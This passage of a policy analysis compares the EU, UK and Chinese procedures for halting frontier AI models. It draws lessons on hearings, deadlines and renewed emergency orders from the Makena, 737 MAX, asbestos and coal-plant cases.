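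The regulation sets no time limit on interim bans. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the Commission to set one for similar orders, though it can renew the orders. The AI rules should do the same, because a ban based on an initial assessment could otherwise last until the developer persuaded a court to lift it.

A developer could also argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislature had not granted. The regulation's main legal basis is two provisions of the AI Act, which let the Commission write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither mentions interim bans. The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that Article 94 allows for emergencies, but the regulation refers to orders where Article 93 refers to requests. A committee of member states reviewed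 the regulation, but Parliament and the Council could not have vetoed it as they can a delegated act.

If these rules had been in force in June, the Commission could have banned Fable 5 in Europe on the evening it learned of Amazon's jailbreak. But it would have had to identify a rule that Anthropic seemed to have broken, most likely the duty to reduce systemic risks. Anthropic could have replied that weaker models found the same flaws, and taken that argument to court the next morning.

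#### Fines and courts

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if the developer refuses a request to provide documents, give access to the model or withdraw it. For a company with €20 billion in worldwide annual revenue, the largest possible fine would be €600 million. If the company earned €5 million a day in Europe, that would equal 120 days of its European sales. A fine of that size would deter most companies, though perhaps not one that expected to win a large market by keeping its model on sale.

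Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer gets redacted copies of every document the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the file unredacted if they promise not to show it to their client. The EU designed this arrangement to protect business secrets, but Congress could adapt it for classified evidence by letting a lawyer with a security clearance read material the company can't see.

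A developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But going to court does not automatically suspend a ban, and EU judges rarely suspend one merely because a company is losing money, since they normally consider that damages can make up for financial loss. A developer might therefore win its case only after its model has become obsolete.

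#### What applies at the end of 2026

Enforcement began in August 2026 for new models and will begin in August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025 (PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

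By late July the EU had also amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising systems whose maker also built the underlying model. They kept the 3% limit on fines for model developers.

The Commission can halt a model within a day under published rules, but nobody knows whether it would. It is not known to have restricted any model in its first four months with these powers, which may mean that no model was dangerous enough, that developers gave way in private, or that officials were hesitant. The clearest delay was the two years between the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024 and the start of these powers, a wait that will be three years for older models. The US Commerce Department, using an existing law, acted three days after Fable 5's release.

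### The United Kingdom

Britain's main check on frontier models is the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists. The institute tests models before release with developers' consent, and it has no power to delay a launch. In October the minister for AI told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The institute was then testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

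This arrangement is quick because nobody has to apply or wait for a ruling. But it makes Britain dependent on the developers and on the US government, whose framework left allied governments unsure in August whether they could be trusted partners. If the institute found a serious fault and the developer launched anyway, it could do little more than warn people.

#### The "last-resort" clause

In June, members of Parliament debated giving ministers an emergency shutdown power. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it as a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). Eleven others backed the clause, including two Conservatives.

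The clause would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. To use this power, a minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Unlike the two American bills from July, the clause set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and "large-scale disruption" to essential services would have been enough.

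Within seven days of a shutdown, the minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The clause did not require a warning to the company or an end date for the shutdown. A data centre could not reopen until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

The clause also provided a route to the High Court, which could cancel or change the measures and order compensation. But on its wording, this route covered only a second set of powers, to close premises or switch off systems when an operator seemed to be breaching the emergency regulations. An operator that obeyed the original shutdown order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to compensation. The requirement to give the operator written reasons also covered only the second set of powers. Sobel probably meant both safeguards to apply to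 every shutdown, and a short amendment could have fixed this.

Ministers could not have used the clause to stop a release, because it applied only once AI had helped to compromise a network. It would also have been little use against a model running in an American data centre. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) transcribes the same debate, in which Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, cited the US withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreign users four days earlier as a warning about relying on foreign technology.

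The idea returned in the House of Lords in September, when the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called shutdown powers a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Days later the government rejected the proposal. The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

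That is a good argument against trying to keep a dangerous capability out of Britain, since an attacker could use the model from another country, but a poor one against switching off a runaway system in a London data centre, which would stop at least that copy. The objection was also about whether a shutdown would work, not whether a report to Parliament or a court case would have made it too slow.

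#### Powers over suppliers

The government had asked for another power, with weaker safeguards, less than three weeks before it rejected the shutdown power. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already let ministers order a regulated company to take any action that was "necessary and proportionate for national security", as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Amendments published in August would also let ministers order companies in sectors such as energy, health and data centres to stop using a particular supplier.

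According to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, ministers could block a supplier in secret. They would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, but not the supplier, and would not have to send the supplier a copy. They could also forbid the company to discuss the order. Britain's earlier law against Huawei equipment in phone networks required ministers to designate the supplier publicly.

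An AI developer would presumably count as a supplier. If ministers told hospitals and power companies to stop using its model, the developer might lose those customers without knowing about the order. It could in principle ask a court to review the order, but only if it found out about it. Parliament would be better informed, since ministers intend to lay copies of directions before it unless national security prevents this (TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

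In an amendment of 19 October, the government added a clause on AI itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer merely because a British energy company used its model. Smith also objects that the government introduced it at the last substantive stage, when Parliament had little time to examine it. The objection is fair, and consulting on the regulations later would only partly answer it, because Parliament would already have granted the power.

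Britain offers almost no direct evidence on whether procedure slows officials down, because it has never halted a frontier model. Delayed launches offer some indirect evidence. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. No British official had a statutory power to approve or refuse those releases, so developers evidently delay launches even where they don't need official approval. The AI Act may partly explain the EU's higher figure, but European privacy and competition law could also explain it. Even if the AI Act accounted for the whole difference between the EU and the UK, it would have affected about one release in 25.

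### China

China's interim rules for public generative AI took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A laboratory can therefore use a powerful model internally without registering it under these rules, although other laws still apply.

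In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice there are two procedures. The lighter one is the algorithm filing, which the company submits within ten working days of starting the service. Officials then have 30 working days to register a complete filing or reject an incomplete one with reasons. The heavier one is registering the generative AI service itself, which goes through the provincial office to the national regulator before launch. The interim measures set no deadline for this registration. An app that only calls a model someone else has registered usually goes through a simpler local process.

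#### A published pass mark

China publishes more exact criteria than the United States does. A 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks and specifies how to test for them. Under the 2024 version, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When human reviewers check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

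These criteria mostly concern content. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, and other groups cover discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers. The standard shows that a government can publish a numerical pass mark for a model, but not that it could do so for hacking ability, where knowing the test helps a developer cheat.

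Officials also have a lot of discretion. The phrase about influencing public opinion is broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot, and the regulator asks its own questions in addition to checking the developer's results. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. Staff asked other companies what to change and guessed at the rest, and the model passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. One company's experience may not be typical, but it closely resembles the American complaint that developers have to guess what would satisfy the government.

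#### Registration or licence?

China has a similar dispute over de facto licensing. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, officials normally have 20 working days to decide on a licence application, which can be extended by ten. If they refuse, they must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. But a government department can't create a new licence by itself, and the interim measures are departmental rules, so officially a company only files its service with the regulator. It still has to wait for the result, as a licence applicant would, but it isn't clear that it has an applicant's rights.

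A company can sue or ask a higher authority to reconsider a decision. If the decision came from the national regulator, the request goes back to that same regulator. No AI developer is known to have overturned a refusal in court. The law gives a company little help when officials haven't answered, and few companies would want to antagonise a regulator that will review their next product.

Once a service is running, Chinese officials can warn the company, order it to correct a fault and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They have suspended small services. In 2024, for example, the internet regulator in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, suspended an AI writing website's text generation for 15 days because it had produced prohibited content. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the national regulator can have it blocked.

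China's regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. Officials can evidently handle many models even with published criteria and prior review. But the total excludes services that failed or gave up, and it doesn't show how long the others waited. China's speed may also depend on the discretion its published standard leaves officials, since they can decide more quickly when they needn't explain a refusal.

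#### The legislation announced in November

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The government had listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans without producing one, so legislation may not come quickly. The standards could cover training and internal use, which the interim measures largely do not regulate.

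A statute could also create a formal licence, which the internet regulator can't do by itself. Developers would then face a stricter requirement on paper, but they could gain a deadline for the regulator's decision, written reasons for a refusal and a clearer right to challenge it.

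## What other industries show about procedure and safety

Governments have halted too few frontier models to show whether procedure improves such decisions. Regulators of medicines, aircraft, chemicals and power plants have much longer records, though AI differs from all of these industries. A leading model may be obsolete within months, only a few companies build one, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

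### A hearing before the halt or after it

Officials who want to halt a model can hear the developer before or after they act. If they hear the developer first, a dangerous model stays in use until the hearing ends. The expected harm is *p* × *h* × *d*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *h* is the daily harm if it is, and *d* is the number of days the hearing takes. If they halt the model first, a safe model stays offline until someone reviews the halt. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*, where *c* is the daily loss from keeping a safe model offline and *r* is the number of days until the review. The hearing should come first when its expected harm is lower than the expected loss from halting first.

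The following two cases use invented numbers. In both, there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, a prior hearing takes 20 days, and keeping a safe model offline costs $10 million a day. In the first case, the suspected danger is a jailbreak that helps petty criminals do $5 million of damage a day. In the second, it is a one-in-1,000 chance each day of a $500 billion catastrophe, which averages $500 million a day.

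| Suspected danger | Hearing first | Halt first, review after 45 days | Halt first, review after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty crime | $10 million | $405 million | $90 million |
| Catastrophe | $1 billion | $405 million | $90 million |

Officials should hear from the company before acting on the jailbreak, but should halt the model before a hearing if they suspect a catastrophe. Halting first is then better whenever *p* exceeds *cr*/(*hd* + *cr*), which is about 4.3% if review takes 45 days and 1% if it takes ten. Fast review therefore helps both developers and people who want officials to halt models on slight suspicion, because a mistaken halt ends sooner.

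The model assumes that the hearing and the review both reach the right answer, and that a halt stops the harm. If the developer has published the weights, a halt prevents little harm, so there is much less reason to act before a hearing. Officials can justify almost any halt by assuming a large enough *h*, so someone outside the agency needs to check their claim of urgency.

### Makena and the cost of a prior hearing

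In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The agency used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a promising drug while it runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The results of that trial, which included about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. Among women who took Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

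On 5 October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the drug Makena, but the law entitled the maker to a hearing first. The hearing took place two years later and lasted three days. The FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market, and the agency withdrew it on 6 April 2023. Makena remained available for the 913 days between the proposal and the withdrawal.

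The hearing had some value, because an earlier panel had supported withdrawal by only nine votes to seven and the maker argued that the drug might still help women at higher risk. But it didn't change the outcome, and the wait for it was far longer than the hearing itself. A company gains from delay if its product stays on sale until the hearing. If officials halt sales first, they have less reason to hurry, which is an argument for the FRONTIER Act's rule that a provisional order lapses if they don't decide in time.

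Congress shortened this procedure in December 2022. For accelerated approvals, a maker now gets written reasons, a meeting with the FDA's leadership and a written appeal instead of the old hearing. The FDA first used the new procedure on a cancer drug, Pepaxto, and took about seven and a half months, which was much faster than before and still gave the company a chance to reply. This is weak evidence, however, because the maker had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States.

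The warning about long hearings applies strongly to AI. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in a little over four months, so a 913-day procedure would outlast several generations of models. The Makena case is weaker evidence of how accurate an AI hearing would be, because a randomised trial could test the drug's benefit, but no similar trial can measure how many crimes a model would make possible.

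### The 737 MAX and a power that officials did not use

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, software had pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. During the 132 days between the crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have grounded the 737 MAX by emergency order, without a hearing. Instead it told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on the software.

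FAA staff estimated in December 2018 that the Boeing 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault in its flight control software. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a hearing in the House of Representatives. After a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for a grounding, but ordered one the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

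Hearing rights did not cause the FAA's delay. A law requiring the agency to publish the December estimate and its reasons for letting the aircraft fly might have made it act sooner, because pilots and foreign regulators could have challenged those reasons before the second crash. By contrast, when a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. That fault was easy to see, and the agency had its experience from 2019.

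This evidence transfers fairly well to AI because officials will depend on developers for technical information, as the FAA depended on Boeing, and may hesitate to halt a product that millions of people use. But a plane crash is obvious, while a hospital may never find out which AI model an attacker used, so an AI regulator could miss the event that would have prompted it to act. Requiring officials to explain in writing why they did not act on a serious warning would help more than just giving them the power to act faster.

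### Public warnings about a named company

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can publish about a manufacturer. The commission must normally give the company at least 15 days to comment before publishing information that identifies it, and must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. It can shorten the comment period if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require this. Stricter limits apply to disclosing the hazard reports that companies must file.

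In 2019 the commission accidentally gave the magazine *Consumer Reports* unredacted data on the Rock 'n Play, a sloping infant sleeper that Fisher-Price had sold for about ten years. The commission and the company warned parents about it on 5 April, citing ten deaths. On 8 April *Consumer Reports* linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, and on 12 April Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of them.

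The magazine's report probably hastened the recall, although paediatricians were also demanding one and the commission was already investigating. The best argument for section 6(b) is that it prevents false accusations, but this episode can't show how many it has prevented. A warning that wrongly names a small manufacturer could ruin the company before anyone corrects the mistake.

The case for publicizing dangers applies only partly to AI. A parent who hears that an infant sleeper is dangerous can stop using it, but attackers can still use a dangerous model against a hospital that has cancelled its own subscription. Publishing a jailbreak could also help attackers. However, a short notice that officials had halted a model over its hacking ability would give them little help, and users would want to know why the model was suddenly unavailable. The FRONTIER Act does not require such a notice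 for provisional orders.

### The asbestos ban and the burden of proof

In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products containing asbestos, after ten years of work and more than 100 studies. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to support the ban with substantial evidence and to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling the risk. The EPA estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

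In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The agency had compared a ban mainly with doing nothing. The judges thought the statute required it to consider milder measures, such as warning labels and limits on particular uses, and to show why each was inadequate. They also criticised how the agency counted costs and benefits, and found that it had not given the industry a fair chance to comment on some of its evidence.

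The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that section for the next 25 years. The ruling was only part of the reason, since administrations also differed in how much they wanted to regulate. But it had made a ban very hard to justify, even for a substance well known to cause cancer. Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

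Officials regulating AI would find such a burden even harder to meet, because they would not have decades of medical records or ten years to prepare. But an order against one model involves far fewer products and uses than a national asbestos ban. The EPA's experience is therefore a good argument against making officials prove that every milder measure would fail, but not against making them explain why they rejected the obvious ones. For example, if a developer offers to disable the dangerous function, officials should have to explain why that is not enough.

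### Decisions made just before a deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to fund faster reviews, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by fixed deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the pre-deadline drugs (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5).

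The intervals are wide because companies withdraw few drugs. If 2% of the other drugs later left the market, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply that about 10% of the pre-deadline drugs did too, but the interval is consistent with anything from 2.6% to 36%.

FDA staff replied that the study contained errors and that the association was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own data. Carpenter's team corrected its data and maintained its conclusion. A larger study by Carpenter and three other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. It also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

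Neither study was an experiment, and drugs that the FDA approves just before a deadline may be harder to judge than those it approves early, which could explain some of the difference. Given both studies, it is still reasonably likely that deadlines cause some hasty approvals. A drug is not automatically approved when the FDA misses its deadline, so the pressure should be greater under an AI rule that lets a developer release its model when time runs out.

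Carpenter's finding is moderately useful for AI. Reviewers of any product can rush, and 30 days is much shorter than the six to twelve months the FDA usually allowed. But after a hasty approval, a developer can correct a hosted model more easily than a drug company can change a pill. A developer can't do the same for a model whose weights are open, so a deadline that triggers automatic approval would be most dangerous for those models. There are so few developers that researchers may never have enough AI decisions to repeat Carpenter's analysis.

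### Temporary orders that officials keep renewing

A time limit on an emergency order achieves little if officials can issue the same order again. In the 1970s, American law let the Securities and Exchange Commission suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without a hearing. The commission suspended trading in Canadian Javelin for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. Samuel Sloan, a shareholder, challenged this in court, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the commission could not keep extending a suspension on the same facts. Congress had provided a separate procedure, with notice and a hearing, for longer suspensions.

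The Energy Department has a stronger legal basis for renewals. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets it order companies to generate electricity in an emergency. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that supported a challenge to recent orders, notes that Congress added a 90-day limit in 2015. But that limit covers orders that might conflict with environmental law, and Congress expressly allowed the department to renew them.

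Earlier orders under this section were often short. At the request of electric utilities, the Energy Department issued an order lasting about six weeks for Hurricane Laura in 2020 and one lasting four days for Hurricane Milton in 2024. But on 23 May 2025, the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its owner planned to close it. By January 2026, similar orders covered six plants, and the department had denied every request to reconsider them (Kranz, 2026, *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*). Utility Dive reported that the department had let none of the orders lapse.

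The department argued that the law covers shortages of power plants and sudden rises in demand. Utility Dive reported that at oral argument in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would stop the power from being "carte blanche" for an interested energy secretary. On 11 September, Pillard wrote for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel that there had been no emergency within the meaning of the law. The court called the power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (ABC News, *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026) and wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

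The ruling came 476 days after the Department of Energy's first order and more than a year after that order expired. By then the department was on its sixth order. Its public docket for the sixth order, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), shows why these orders are hard to challenge before they expire. The department issued the order on 14 August. Michigan and others asked it to reconsider on 11 September, a step the law requires before they can go to court. The department did not rule on the requests, and announced on 15 October, with 30 days of the order left, that they had been denied by operation of law.

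The department issued a seventh order on 13 November, two months after losing in court. By then the owner had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). States led by West Virginia asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). On 8 December, Howland (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* that the court had rejected the department's own attempt to overturn the ruling.

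These cases apply well to AI because they concern the wording of time limits more than the technology. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act follows *Sloan* for provisional orders but puts no limit on renewals of final ones. If a court took 476 days to rule, a developer losing $10 million a day would lose almost $4.8 billion. Congress could set a deadline for the court to rule and bar officials from renewing an order on grounds a court has already rejected.

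The parallel is weaker in one respect. Market rules may let a power plant's owner recover its extra costs from customers, so states and environmental groups had more reason than the owner to challenge the orders. An AI developer would bear most of the loss from a halt itself, and would probably either sue at once or give officials what they wanted.

### A cyber threat that does not end

A court may accept repeated emergency orders when the threat persists. In October 2022 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered railways to strengthen their cyber defences. The directive expired after a year, but the agency has issued an updated version every year since. Canadian National's American subsidiaries challenged the 2024 version in *Grand Trunk v. TSA*.

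Two rail associations supported the challenge. According to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*, they accepted that the TSA could skip public comment when it had to protect transport immediately, but said it had not shown an emergency that justified continual renewals. They also complained that the renewals kept them out of the rulemaking process. That complaint was reasonable, since the TSA did not propose a permanent rule for public comment until November 2024, two years after the first directive.

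The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the agency on 21 August 2025 (Bott, 2025, *7th Circ. Backs TSA's Cybersecurity Rules For Railroads*). It held that the continuing threat was an emergency under the TSA's statute. The agency did not have to take comments first or weigh costs against benefits (Justia, *Transportation Law Opinion Summaries*). According to the opinion, the judges relied only on information in the directives, not on the classified material the agency had given them.

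This ruling is relevant to AI because the threat of AI-assisted hacking will also last for years. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk loosely, so a court could well treat a permanent danger as an emergency under that bill too. But the TSA told railways to improve their security while letting them keep running trains, and judges might be less patient with repeated orders that kept a product off the market. The government also won without classified evidence, which suggests that it can sometimes defend a cybersecurity decision in public.

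### Does procedure make agencies sluggish?

McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that strict review by courts and repeated reviews by the White House had made rulemaking so laborious that agencies avoided it, a problem legal scholars call ossification. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) describes an example. Congress created a federal agency in the 1960s to set safety standards for new cars. After courts rejected some of its most ambitious standards, the agency turned increasingly to recalls, which judges were much readier to uphold. But a recall only repairs a defect in cars people already own, whereas a standard can make every new car safer.

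Yackee and Yackee tested whether procedural requirements slow federal rulemaking, a problem known as ossification. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) examined federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies generally issued large numbers of rules fairly quickly. Extra procedures did not consistently slow them down, and some were associated with faster completion. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined rulemaking at the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 and again found only weak and mixed evidence of ossification.

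Their counts are good evidence against the claim that procedure slows all rulemaking. But they omit rules that agencies never proposed because the work seemed hopeless, and they give a minor rule the same weight as a major one. The most contested rules can take far longer. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had taken more than seven years on average to issue a major safety standard, and that individual standards had taken from 15 months to 19 years.

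General rules for frontier models would probably resemble OSHA's standards more than the average federal rule, because wealthy companies would contest them and the science is unsettled. These studies offer little evidence on how fast an agency can halt one product. They suggest that if Congress makes general rules hard to issue and individual orders easy, officials will rely on orders, as the car safety agency did. Developers would then have to infer the government's standards from a series of halts.

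### Would strict courts make emergency regulators hesitate?

Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, makes a similar argument about financial emergencies. The Federal Reserve can lend in "unusual and exigent" circumstances, a phrase the law does not define. Since *Loper Bright*, regulators can't expect courts to accept their reading of it. Menon fears they will act too late or too cautiously, because a court might undo a rescue and leave them with the blame. A bank run can cause serious damage in hours, long before a court could rule.

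Menon was replying to Samer Saffarini, who argued in a 2025 article in the same law review that strict review discourages agencies from "crying wolf" and still lets them respond to real emergencies. Menon's best answer is that a real crisis may require a very large action, so the major questions doctrine could deter regulators even when nobody doubts the emergency.

Menon offers little data on this hesitation. The essay cites research finding that courts struck down many pandemic rules and that agencies eventually replaced fewer of them, but agencies also needed fewer rules as the pandemic faded. OSHA's history is somewhat better evidence. Its statute lets it issue a six-month emergency standard when workers face grave danger. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit counted ten such standards in 50 years. Six faced court challenges, and only one of those survived. OSHA issued no emergency standards between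 1983 and 2021. Fear of losing in court probably contributed to this gap, though several administrations in that period also wanted little new regulation.

The Campbell orders suggest the opposite, since the Energy Department issued another one after a unanimous ruling against it. Strict review may therefore deter a cautious regulator more than a determined one. A careful official could delay a justified halt to an AI deployment, while an official with a grudge could order a halt and defend it in court later.

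Menon proposes that Congress define the triggers for emergency action in advance. The essay's main model is the Stafford Act, the US disaster relief law, which lists hurricanes, earthquakes and other events that count as a major disaster. The Act is less precise than Menon suggests, because it also lets the president declare an "emergency" whenever the president determines that federal help is needed to save lives or protect property.

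Menon concedes that regulators would lose the freedom to act when no listed trigger applied. That loss would be greater in AI than in banking, because legislators have seen many bank runs but can't list dangers that no model has yet posed. Congress could reduce the loss, while still giving officials legal certainty in the cases it foresaw, by combining specific triggers with a narrower general power. Officials could halt a model for 45 days if it passed a published danger threshold or escaped its developer's control, and for perhaps ten days if they found a serious danger that the law didn't list.
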